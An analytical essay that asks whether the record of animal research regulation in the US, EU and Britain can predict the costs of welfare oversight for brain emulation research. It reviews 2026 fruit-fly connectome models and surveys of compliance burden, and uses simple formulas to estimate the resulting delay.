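# What the costs of animal research rules can tell us about welfare oversight of brain emulation

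## Brain emulation, animal research rules and the argument that connects them

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail and build from the scan a program that works the way the original did. Nobody has yet done this convincingly, even for a fly. An emulated mouse brain might be able to suffer as a mouse can, so several philosophers have proposed giving emulations protections like those that laboratory animals have. Rules for laboratory animals have been in force for decades, and they take up researchers' money and time. The question is whether anyone can predict from that record how much money and time emulation research would need for welfare oversight, meaning rules and review that protect research subjects from suffering.

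### What counts as an emulation

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defines a brain emulation as software that, when it runs, has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain" (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, use a less demanding definition, in which an emulation mirrors the causal structure of a brain "to a selected level of detail".

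A crude model of every neuron in a fly's brain is already an emulation under the looser definition, but under Sandberg's it isn't one until somebody shows that the omitted details make no difference to how the brain works. Any rule that protects "emulations" would have to specify which definition it uses, or it would be unclear which laboratories had to follow it.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), from the newsletter Preserving Hope, compares a weather simulation with an emulator of an old games console. The simulation approximates the atmosphere and drifts away from the real weather when run too far ahead. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's hardware, so a game behaves on a laptop as it did on the original machine. Brain emulation in the strict sense aims for the same kind of fidelity as the console emulator, but how much biological detail that would take is an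 open question.

Even a faithful copy of a brain might not feel anything. Chomanski reports an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on the particular hardware of neurons, for instance on how they convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a program would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than proponents of emulation suppose before it had any chance of being conscious.

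### The fly models of 2026

An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make a connectome, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal, has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections.

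A wiring map can't be run as a simulation on its own, so modellers have to add rules for how the neurons behave. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fly in 2024 with about the simplest rules possible (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In their model, every neuron works the same way. It adds up its inputs, loses some of the accumulated charge over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of the link from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *c* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*. Here *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, counted as positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. Although the model is crude, it could predict which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar.

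In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, connected this brain model to a simulated fly body and released a video of the simulated fly walking, grooming and eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the mechanism. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software translates the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, into instructions like "forward" or "turn". Controllers already trained to imitate how real flies walk move the legs, the movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

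Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced this on social media as the uploading of a fruit fly. Futurism quoted his co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, calling it "a copy of a biological brain". Many neuroscientists objected, mainly because the simulated body already has controllers for walking and grooming, so almost any signal that triggers the right one at the right moment will look like a fly on screen. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests imagining the connectome replaced with a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk), which would produce much the same video.

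Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, her team attached a simulated worm connectome to the fly body and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to fit a network that translates the worm's motor signals into fly leg movements, and the fly body walked. A reviewer at the journal eLife thought the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, was primarily intended to dispel Eon's claims, though Brunton's team had started the project in December, before the video came out. Accounts differ on how closely the experiment matches Eon's method. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while Eon's own account describes links that its engineers set by hand. In either case, if the parts between the brain and the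 legs can make a fly body walk with a worm's connectome, walking is poor evidence about the brain.

Eon Systems concedes most of this. It lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the things its model largely lacks, and describes the activity in the fly's visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'". Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was not a full copy of a fly. The remaining dispute is mostly about words, which is why Carboncopies, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

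The newest advance is the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which an international consortium published on 3 September 2026. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. It is the first fly map in which an intact neck joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Eon's model had no nerve cord, which is one reason it had to rely on ready-made controllers.

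Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault, writing on 14 September, found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could check didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had overlearned a single track and made little use of its visual input. He pointed out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Some people online had begun to worry that the virtual flies were being tortured. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The technical record supports the first claim well. The second is a reasonable judgement for models this simple, but there is no agreed test for consciousness that could confirm it.

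So in late 2026 there are coarse working models of a whole fly brain but no emulation in Sandberg's sense. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* names larval zebrafish and a small adult fish, *Danionella*, as the mappers' next targets. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years of its March announcement. Most of the field would call that very optimistic. Mapping the male fly took about a year of labour for every 3,800 neurons, and at that rate a mouse would take over 18,000 years, so the plan depends on far better automation.

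### The 3Rs, and who wants to borrow them

The ethics of animal experiments in most countries goes back to *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, a 1959 book by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch. They proposed three aims, now called the 3Rs. Replacement means using methods that avoid animals where possible. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Refinement means changing procedures and housing so that the animals suffer less, for example by giving pain relief. Governments later built review systems around these aims, such as the committees that approve animal work inside American institutions and the project authorisation that EU law requires.

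Sandberg applied this thinking to software early, in a 2014 paper that proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. In his wording, quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Animal research rules are strict about pinching a laboratory rat's tail for no reason. In Sandberg's example, a scientist wearing virtual reality gloves pinches the tail of a simulated rat instead. Since nobody can be sure that the simulated rat feels nothing, Sandberg would have the scientist treat it like a real one.

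Much here depends on what counts as countervailing evidence. Asked for an example, Sandberg suggested electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would show that the simulation wasn't close at all. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also mean that there was no consciousness, though he found that case more worrying. He also thought that refinement could go further in software than in live animals, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. In a talk the following year, which *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises, he called for a "virtual lab animal ethics".

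The principle would impose almost no obligations today, because the existing models are of flies, and even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. But British law, for example, covers experiments on all living vertebrates, including fish, so a faithful fish emulation is probably the first on the current agenda that would bring real obligations.

*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) is more tentative. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was then Sandberg's colleague at Oxford, sets out the 3Rs and suggests that "something like" them might guide research on some types of digital creature. But he adds that digital minds may differ from animal minds in many ways, so we can't assume that what suits one will suit the other. He expects those differences to bring new opportunities as well as new difficulties.

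*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) covers AI systems more broadly, especially language models, and advises the companies that build them. It lists research ethics frameworks, which include animal research committees, among the templates those companies could consider when writing welfare policies. It treats these templates as sources of inspiration and, in some cases, "cautionary tales", so animal research oversight is at best a partial model.

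Chomanski looks at existing institutions more closely and doubts that they would adequately protect emulated minds. He considers placing research on emulated minds under ethics review boards, an idea he draws from the philosopher John Basl, but finds little solid evidence that such boards protect research subjects. He then considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals. The Act excludes rats and mice, the species that researchers use most, and some legal scholars think that the authorities under-enforce the protections it does provide. He suggests that emulated animals could also be excluded or poorly protected.

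### Why the speed of emulation matters

Some people who work on AI safety think it matters a lot whether emulation arrives before de novo AGI, meaning general artificial intelligence that engineers build and train without copying a brain. An emulated person would have human motives and a human way of thinking, which people have long experience of living with, whereas the motives of a de novo system could be strange and hard to check. On this view it would be safer for emulation to come first, so every year that oversight adds to emulation research reduces safety. Others think that slowing the research might be a benefit, because a research programme is much more likely to get part of the way to emulation than all the way, and the partial results could speed up ordinary AI development. Bradley and Saad favour delay for a different reason. They argue that making an emulated mind safe would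 involve confining it, watching it and altering its goals, and that developers should hold off creating such minds until they can answer the ethical problems this raises.

### The argument in steps

These points suggest an argument about emulation based on the record of animal research rules. No author appears to have set it out in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. The idea of extending animal protections to software comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the claim about cost is added here.

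1. Animal research rules slowed or redirected research by some amount.
2. Welfare oversight of emulation would work in a similar way to those rules.
3. So welfare oversight would slow or redirect emulation research by a similar amount.

The argument alone doesn't show whether oversight is a good idea. If the amount in the first premise is large, the argument is a case against oversight, at least for people who want emulation to arrive early, but a small amount makes it reassuring.

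"Some amount" must be defined before anyone can measure it. For the race with AGI, the relevant quantity is the counterfactual slowdown, meaning how much later a result arrives than it would have without the rules. Money and staff hours are a poor guide to that, because a laboratory that fills in forms while it waits for a microscope can spend many hours on them without finishing any later. Rules can also redirect research without slowing it. A team that switches species or moves abroad may lose no time and still end up doing different science than it had planned.

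The first premise can be read in two ways. The first reading is that committee review, paperwork and waiting for permission held back a substantial amount of research and drove some of it elsewhere. The second is that the rules irritated researchers but had little effect on the pace of science. Chomanski comes closest to supporting the second reading, since a law that excludes most laboratory animals can't have burdened most laboratory work. But he is writing about how badly the law protects animals, and he makes no claim about speed. The Act is also only one part of the American rules, and other parts do cover rats and mice.

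His evidence makes the apparently low cost of animal research rules less reassuring. If the rules were cheap because they demanded little and few people enforced them, the record shows what weak oversight costs. Sandberg and Bostrom want protection that works, which could cost more.

The objection to the second premise is that the cases differ, because a programmer can copy an emulation, restore it from a saved state or edit its pain away, and nobody can do that to a mouse. The dispute is about the reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one, and Bostrom's own caution supports the objection. If the objection is right, the animal record gives no estimate for emulation, high or low, and a finding that the rules cost laboratories very little would not be evidence that oversight of emulation would cost little.

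Even if both premises hold, "a similar amount" can mean either a fixed wait at the start of each project or a fixed share of the work. If animal rules typically delayed a two-year project by two months, an emulation programme that ran for twenty years under one approval would lose two months in the first case and twenty months in the second.

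## What the rules require and the kinds of cost they create

Oversight can delay a project once at the start or slow it throughout, depending on what the rules require a laboratory to do and when. For example, suppose a team wants to record the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then map the wiring of the same tissue, which would provide useful data for emulating a mouse brain. The team anaesthetises the mouse, opens its skull and fits a small glass window. After the mouse recovers, the team shows it images for several weeks while a microscope records the neurons through the window. Then the team kills the mouse and prepares its brain for the electron microscope.

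### The experiment in the United States

Two sets of federal rules might apply to this mouse. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture, enforces the first, which comes from the Animal Welfare Act of 1966. The Act's definition of "animal" includes dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals. In May 2002, Congress amended the Act to exclude birds, rats and mice bred for research, according to a later rule notice on govinfo, the government's online document service. So the Act doesn't cover the mouse.

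The other set is the *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), from the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The policy covers every live vertebrate in work that the Public Health Service, which includes NIH, conducts or pays for. National Science Foundation grants bring the same duty (Holthaus, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020, *Facilitating collaborative animal research*). The mouse experiment therefore needs full review if it has an NIH grant. A company that paid for the same experiment with investors' money might face no federal review, although state or city rules could still apply. Eon Systems would be in that position if it did its own mouse work with private funds.

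Under NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, a university must have an approved Animal Welfare Assurance on file by the time it receives the grant. The Assurance describes the university's whole animal programme, including the floor area of each facility, and lasts up to five years. One Assurance covers every project, so the mouse team normally isn't involved in it.

The team does have to write the protocol, the plan that goes to the university's Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC). OLAW requires the committee to have at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, someone whose main concerns are outside science (such as a lawyer or member of the clergy) and someone with no other connection to the university. One person can fill more than one role. For species covered by the Animal Welfare Act, three members are enough.

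The team has to state the species and the approximate number of animals, justify both, describe everything it will do to them, and explain how it will limit pain and how it will kill them. Every committee member receives a list of the proposed projects and can call for a full meeting, where approval takes a majority of the quorum present. If nobody calls for one, the chair picks at least one qualified member to review the protocol. Reviewers can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full committee can refuse it. Neither set of American rules gives the committee a deadline.

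Once the work starts, the committee inspects all the animal facilities every six months and must approve any significant change to the experiment before the team makes it. It reviews the whole protocol again at least every three years, and it can suspend the work.

The committee oversees animal care and has limited power over the science. *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, a section of the Animal Welfare Act regulations in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), doesn't allow committees to set standards for the design or conduct of research. A committee can insist on better pain relief after the skull surgery, but it would have trouble refusing the project because it found the visual cortex uninteresting. However, the government principles that OLAW prints with its policy do ask researchers to consider a procedure's relevance to health, knowledge or the good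 of society.

Under the same regulations, investigators must describe how they looked for alternatives to painful procedures and assure in writing that they aren't needlessly repeating earlier work. Those duties don't bind the mouse team, since the Act leaves out its animals. But under the government principles, all federally funded researchers should consider methods such as "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems". American policy already treats simulation as a way to spare animals, which would become awkward if a simulation were detailed enough to need protection itself.

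### The experiment in the European Union and Britain

In Paris or Munich, the experiment falls under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which member states put into effect through national law. It applies to anyone who uses animals in experiments, whether for profit or not, so a company can't avoid it by funding the research itself.

The Directive covers live vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and mammal foetuses in the last third of development, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. It regulates "procedures", meaning any scientific or educational use that may cause the animal at least as much pain, distress or harm as a properly inserted needle. Opening a skull easily passes that threshold. Killing an animal solely for its tissue is not a procedure, so a team that killed a mouse only to map its brain would generally not need permission for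 the project, although the rules on housing and humane killing would still apply.

The mouse team needs two permissions. First, the institute must be authorised as an establishment, which requires suitable buildings, trained staff, a designated veterinarian and an internal body that advises on animal welfare. Like the American Assurance, this authorisation covers every project there. Second, the team must get authorisation for the project from a public authority. The application includes the proposal, details such as the pain relief and statistical design, and an anonymous summary for the public, which the state publishes once it approves the project.

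The authority then carries out a harm-benefit analysis, which the American rules don't spell out. It weighs the animals' suffering against what the project is likely to achieve, and it must refuse a project that fails the evaluation. It also checks the project against the 3Rs and assigns each procedure to one of four severity classes: non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe. The Directive lists opening the skull, with general anaesthesia and suitable pain relief, as an example of a moderate procedure. If a project involves severe procedures or any monkeys, the authority must assess afterwards what it achieved and what the animals went through.

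Unlike the United States, the European Union sets a time limit for the decision. Under Article 41, the authority must evaluate the project, decide, and tell the applicant within 40 working days (about eight weeks) of receiving a complete and correct application. If the project is complex or spans several disciplines, the authority can extend the period once, by up to 15 working days, for a total of about eleven weeks. A team that leaves something out of its application can wait longer, because the period starts only once the application is complete.

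Authorisation lasts for up to five years. During that time the team needs a new evaluation only for changes that may make things worse for the animals, whereas in the United States a committee must approve any significant change to their care or use. Each year inspectors visit at least a third of the establishments that use animals and every establishment with monkeys, sometimes without warning.

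Britain wrote most of this into its Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 before it left the EU. A team there needs a licence for the establishment, another for the project, and a personal licence for each person who carries out procedures. The British government's online copy of the EU Directive has not been updated with amendments since the end of 2020, so the two systems can now diverge.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists only one update to the Directive's technical annexes since November 2018. The 2024 update revised the housing rules for cephalopods, zebrafish and perching birds, along with the approved methods of killing cephalopods and zebrafish. When the EU adopted the Directive in 2010, there was too little evidence to set suitable standards for these animals. Legal protection for octopuses took only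 one sentence to write, but suitable standards for their care came fourteen years later. Emulations would be much less familiar than octopuses, so standards for them could take even longer to develop.

### Which animals the rules cover

The table shows which rules apply to some of the animals neuroscientists use. The column for the Public Health Service (PHS) policy assumes the work has federal funding.

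| Animal | Animal Welfare Act | PHS policy | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit or monkey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse or rat bred for research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zebrafish larva | No | From hatching | Once it feeds independently |
| Octopus | No | No | Yes |
| Fruit fly | No | No | No |

Protection for larvae starts at different points because OLAW applies its policy to the young of egg-laying animals only after they hatch, while the Directive covers larvae once they can feed independently. In zebrafish these points are only a couple of days apart, but many experiments take place in those days, and larval zebrafish are among the next animals that brain mappers plan to work on. None of the three sets of rules protects fruit flies. These gaps give researchers a reason to prefer some species to others, and a later section looks at whether they do.

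### What a laboratory would do anyway

*Facilitating the Research Process* (2018), a chapter in a handbook for managers of animal facilities, defines regulatory burden as the total effort and cost of achieving and maintaining compliance. That definition suits a manager who has to budget for compliance, but it is too broad for working out how the rules affected science, because it includes things that a careful laboratory would have paid for even without the rules.

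Whatever the rules, the mouse team would anaesthetise its animals and keep the wound clean, since an infected or frightened mouse gives poor recordings. It would also house the mice decently. The handbook chapter cites the practice of changing ventilated mouse cages every two weeks, which spread among laboratories through experience, published studies and manufacturers' information. Such standards mostly improve as the science and equipment do, with little push from regulators. A study that counted clean cages as a compliance cost would therefore overstate the cost of the rules to research.

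Institutions also add their own requirements. The regulations require a complete description of what will happen to the animals, and many universities expand this into a form with separate sections for surgery, aftercare, blood samples, drugs and the rooms where the work takes place. Many American institutions now employ staff to check that laboratories are following their approved protocols, although no federal rule requires this. Accreditation by AAALAC International, a private body that inspects animal programmes, is also voluntary. The chapter attributes most of these additions to a wish to do well and a fear of being found non-compliant.

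Some of these measures are worth the trouble. After outside assessors noticed problems that its own inspections had missed, one institution in the chapter added a veterinarian to the inspection team and trained the committee members. It then found 200% more problems, and more of them directly concerned the animals. Another institution began to inspect rodent laboratories every six months, although the rules required only regular inspection. It found many faults in surgery, trained the people responsible, and after about three years found so few that it cut back visits to laboratories with clean records.

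Duplicate review is harder to defend. If the mouse team records at one hospital and a partner breeds the animals at another, both hospitals' committees may want to see the protocol. Holthaus and colleagues point out that federal agencies don't require more than one committee to review a project. They describe an agreement that lets eighteen institutions in and around Harvard accept each other's reviews, though each kept the right to insist on its own.

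Many of these additions should be counted even though the law doesn't require them, because they exist only because of the law. The annual review shows how hard it can be to separate legal requirements from institutions' own additions. Until 2021, the Animal Welfare Act regulations required committees to review each project every year, while the PHS policy required a complete review only every three years. COGR, an association of research universities, predicted in its *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* that removing the annual requirement would change what institutions did. In *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (2021), APHIS called the annual review redundant and replaced it with a complete review at least every three years. According to an APHIS summary, the purpose was to reduce the burden by aligning the two sets of rules.

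The responses varied. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Annual and De Novo Review* records that its committee dropped the yearly review in September 2022. Washington University in St. Louis' *Continuing Review Policy* (2019, revised January 2022) keeps more frequent reviews for projects where the committee or the funder wants them. SUNY Upstate Medical University's *Annual Review* (2022) still requires a yearly review of every protocol and cites the Animal Welfare Act as one of the reasons. Three universities are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that a practice can outlast the rule that started it, which makes it hard to say exactly how much of the work the law causes.

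Whether to count what institutions add to the rules depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of what a legal reform would save should count only the work that would stop if the rule were removed. A prediction of the cost of emulation oversight should include the additions, because institutions would probably add to new rules too. Both must exclude the cost of ordinary good practice.

### Four kinds of cost

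With that baseline removed, the rules can cost research something in four ways.

Compliance spending is the money and staff time that a laboratory would not have spent without the rule. In the mouse experiment it includes the hours that the team spends on the protocol paperwork, the salaries of the people who run the committee, and the time that scientists on the committee take from their own research. It does not include the anaesthetic, which the laboratory would have bought anyway. Several surveys, covered in the next section, have tried to measure this spending.

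Waiting time is the delay between being ready to do something and having permission to do it. A team still expecting its microscope loses no time by waiting for approval. But if the microscope is ready and the team has bred mice to be the right age in the week it hoped to begin, a two-month wait leaves the mice too old. The team then has to breed another group, so it loses more time than the committee took. There is separate evidence on how long approvals usually take.

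With redirection, the research goes ahead in a different form. The team might have preferred macaque monkeys, whose visual system is much closer to ours. Under the European Union's rules, it would have to justify scientifically why no other species would do. Among procedures likely to give satisfactory results, it would also have to favour those using the animals least able to suffer. So it chooses mice, which are also much cheaper. If we learn less about human vision as a result, that loss won't show up in the accounts or the schedule. Redirection can also improve research when it pushes a team towards a better method it had overlooked.

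The last kind of cost is research that goes undone because of the rules. If the team wanted to record from a chimpanzee, the Directive would stop it, because it bars experiments on great apes except under an emergency clause. It also bars procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting pain that nothing can relieve, with a narrow exception. These prohibitions are easy to find in the text, but projects that scientists drop because they expect a refusal are much harder to find, since a scientist who never applies leaves no record. Counting refusals therefore understates this cost, while counting every abandoned idea would overstate it, because scientists often drop ideas for other good reasons.

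When a team gives up on a monkey study and uses mice instead, the lost study and the switch to mice can look like two of these costs. Anyone adding up the costs should count them once, as the difference in value between the two studies.

### Turning costs into delay

Waiting time and compliance spending are the easiest of the four to quantify, and each needs only a simple formula. Both formulas are simplifications made for this comparison, not findings from the literature on animal research.

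The formula for waiting uses the idea of a critical path, the chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date. If the team can't record before the surgery, and can't map the tissue before it has finished recording, those steps are on the critical path, and a week lost on any of them is a week lost overall. Writing the analysis software can happen alongside, so a week lost there may not matter. The delay is then

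delay = *n* × *w* × *s*

where *n* is the number of approvals that the team must obtain one after another, *w* is the wait for each, and *s* is the share of each wait that falls on the critical path.

If a project would last 60 months without any waiting, one two-month approval that falls entirely on the critical path lengthens it by about 3%. The EU's limit of 40 working days is a little under two months, so it allows a delay close to this. With the full extension, the increase is about 4%.

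If the team applies for approval while it is waiting for a funding decision, *s* is zero and the approval adds nothing. American rules make this possible. OLAW policy normally lets an institution confirm committee approval at any time before the award, and older NIH guidance let applicants wait to send the confirmation until the agency asked for it, after the first round of peer review. An applicant who waits to be asked has probably seen an encouraging score by then, so is less likely to write a protocol for a project that is never funded.

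Ten two-month waits in sequence, all on the critical path, add 20 months, or 33%. This could happen if each stage depended on the last and needed its own permission. For example, the recordings might suggest a drug that the team hadn't planned to use, so it couldn't have applied earlier, and the mice would age during the wait. If the team could keep working through three-quarters of each wait, *s* would be 0.25 and the delay would fall to 5 months, about 8%. The breadth of each approval therefore matters as much as the speed of the reviewers. A protocol that covers a range of likely drugs from the start might need one approval where a narrow one needs four.

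Renewing a protocol usually doesn't delay research, because experiments continue while the committee reviews the paperwork. But at Washington University in St. Louis, if a required review isn't finished in time, the protocol expires and all animal work under it must stop. A forgotten form can then delay the experiments for the whole length of the review.

For spending, suppose that a laboratory's scientific output varies with its budget raised to the power *e*. If *e* is 1, doubling the budget doubles the output. If *e* is 0.5, doubling the budget raises output by only about 41%, because the extra money goes on less productive things. A laboratory that spends a share *c* of its budget on compliance has (1 − *c*) of it left for science, so its output falls to (1 − *c*)<sup>*e*</sup> of what it would have been. When *c* is small,

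loss of output ≈ *e* × *c*

With *c* at 10% and *e* at 0.5, the laboratory loses about 5% of its output. The approximation gets worse as *c* grows. At 40% it gives a loss of 20%, while the exact figure is 22.5%. Estimating *e* is a harder problem, because a laboratory's accounts don't show it and halving it halves the estimated loss. The same cost can also be counted twice. If a scientist fills in forms during a wait that the first formula already covers, the second should include her hours only if she would otherwise have spent them on other research.

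A single wait at the start is a smaller share of a longer project, but the delay caused by compliance spending grows with the project's length. If a twenty-year programme spends 10% of its budget on compliance throughout, and *e* is 0.5, it needs about 5% more time to do the same work, or roughly another 13 months.

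## Money and staff time spent on compliance

The 10% in the last example was only a round number. The real share is hard to find because universities rarely count the time that scientists give to animal committees, or the time spent writing protocols and training staff. The National Research Council's *Strategies That Influence Cost Containment in Animal Research Facilities* (2000), which looked for ways to make animal facilities cheaper, reached that conclusion and also found institutions very reluctant to share financial data. So the evidence is partial, and consists of measurements of what committees cost to run and researchers' estimates of how much of their own time the rules take.

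### What it costs to run a committee

In 1995, seven American research universities tried to estimate what the federal animal rules cost them. The University of Wisconsin-Madison employed the equivalent of eight full-time staff to support its committees by processing protocols, visiting facilities and teaching researchers the rules. Scientists who sat on the committees gave another 4,000 hours a year, equivalent to two more full-time jobs. On average, faculty and staff spent 19 hours on each protocol. Nobody estimated how long the scientists proposing the experiments spent writing and revising those protocols.

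Some of that work was for experiments that never took place. The seven universities wanted committees to stop reviewing protocols for grant applications that NIH's reviewers had already judged not worth funding. This would have removed 10% to 50% of the protocols written for NIH applications, depending on the institution. NIH applicants can now usually get committee approval after peer review, so a committee today may review fewer unfunded projects than Wisconsin's did.

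According to the National Research Council, Yale's medical school surveyed 130 academic institutions in 1999, and 63 replied. Of the 48 that answered the question about their committee's budget, 31 put it above $50,000 a year, and the largest was $301,260. Institutions with large animal programmes budgeted $164,000 a year, compared with $63,000 for those with small ones. These budgets leave out faculty time.

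The sums are small compared with the cost of research. Two-thirds of the institutions in the survey had research budgets above $50 million, and even the largest committee budget would be only 0.6% of that. The percentage would be higher for animal research alone, because those budgets also paid for research without animals. Small programmes generally spent a higher percentage of their research money on compliance than large ones, since even a small programme needs a committee. A startup that had to set up a committee for one project would spend an even higher percentage.

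Most of an animal facility's spending isn't for compliance. Staff account for 50 to 65% of costs, and much of their work, such as feeding mice and washing cages, would be needed even without rules. When Yale's team asked veterinarians and researchers what concerned them most, the daily charge for housing animals ranked first, the shortage of space second, and the burden of regulation tied for third with inadequate support from their institution.

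The University of Arizona's *IACUC Review Fee for External Funding* (2024) charges outside sponsors $3,000 if one designated member reviews the protocol and $3,500 if the full committee does. The fee covers the protocol's three-year life, including amendments, inspections, monitoring and the handling of any breaches. The sponsor owes it even if the research never starts. Dividing the lower fee by Wisconsin's 19 hours gives about $158 an hour, which is plausible for a price that also has to cover overheads and three years of follow-up.

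The *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) found that American investigators with federal money, nearly half of whom had NIH funding, most often received between $100,000 and $299,999 in direct costs, the part of a grant that pays for research rather than university overheads. A grant in the middle of that range, at $200,000 a year, would bring in $600,000 over a protocol's three-year life, and Arizona's fee would be 0.5 or 0.6% of that. The fee would be 3 to 3.5% for a laboratory with only $100,000 to spend over the three years, and a laboratory that needed several protocols would pay the fee for each.

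An NIH grant holder at Arizona pays no fee, because the university exempts federally funded work and covers the cost of review itself. Arizona mainly charges companies, and Eon Systems would be that kind of customer if it paid the university to record from mice. The fee also excludes researchers' time, required training, any changes the committee wants to the experiment, and the wait for approval. A university can charge more or less than the review costs it, so the fee is only a rough guide to that cost.

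### What it costs researchers

The best evidence on researchers' time comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce the paperwork attached to grants. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell 2009) describes the partnership's first survey, which invited 23,325 investigators and received 6,081 responses. Schneider and colleagues repeated the survey in 2012 and received 13,453 responses, a rate of 26%. Scientists who resent paperwork may have been more likely to reply, which would push the time estimates up.

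The 2012 respondents estimated that 42% of their research time on federal projects went to meeting requirements rather than to active research. Writing grant proposals accounts for 15 of the 42 points and writing progress reports for nearly 8. The remaining 19 points include some time spent on animal rules, but also buying equipment and managing staff and budgets, which any laboratory has to do. People often take the 42% as a measure of regulation, which is only part of it. *Compliance Disengagement in Research* (DuBois, Chibnall and Gibbs, 2015), for instance, cites it as time spent "on administrative tasks".

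Animal work ranked as the most burdensome of the 23 duties in the survey. A quarter of respondents had to meet animal care requirements, and 79% of that group said these took substantial time away from their research. Research on human volunteers came next, at about 70%. Of the 6,105 written comments about frustrations, 630 concerned animal committees.

However, Schneider and colleagues asked for ratings rather than hours. Respondents chose between "not at all", "a little bit", "some", "quite a bit" and "very much", and answers of "some" or higher counted as substantial. A scientist who loses a few days a year to tedious forms might well choose "some". The 79% figure therefore shows that the burden is widespread among animal researchers, but it doesn't measure how large the burden is.

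Most of the burden was in getting and keeping permission. Of the researchers who found animal requirements time-consuming, 90% said that writing the first version of a protocol took substantial time, 82% said so of yearly reviews and three-yearly rewrites together, and 78% said so of revisions that reviewers requested. Only 38% said so of keeping veterinary records. Some of the burden of permission should have eased since 2021, when the federal government stopped requiring yearly reviews, at least at universities that dropped them too.

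The survey also allows a rough estimate of how much animal requirements add to a scientist's workload. Investigators who had only the most common duties (managing project finances, managing staff, and reporting how they divided their time between grants) estimated that requirements took up 40% of their time on federal projects. Investigators who also had one specialised set of duties, such as those for animals and laboratory safety, gave an average of 43%. That difference reduces the time left for active research from 60% to 57%, a 5% drop. Respondents spent half their working time on research and 73% of that on federal projects, so someone who worked 50 hours a week would lose about half an hour a week, or roughly 27 hours a year.

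This estimate could be too low or too high. The 43% average includes people whose extra duties concerned human volunteers, subcontracts or other compliance, and animal work had the worst ratings, so animal work may add more than three points. But the animal group's duties also covered chemical and radiation safety, part of the extra time went on longer grant proposals, and a careful team would do some of a protocol's planning anyway. The respondents were principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects. Many other people in a laboratory never write a protocol, so the share for the whole laboratory is probably lower.

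The lead scientist spends 5% of their research time on compliance, and review costs about half a percent of the grant, so the compliance share is probably nearer 5% than 10%. At 5%, the extra 13 months in the earlier example of a twenty-year programme would fall to about six.

### Why the national totals don't help

Much bigger figures appear in debates about research regulation. In COGR's *Report of the Working Group on The Cost of Doing Business* (2003), 25 universities estimated that they would spend $411 million on compliance between 2000 and 2005, or about $2.7 million a year each. The way COGR calculated the total makes it impossible to assign a share of it to animal rules.

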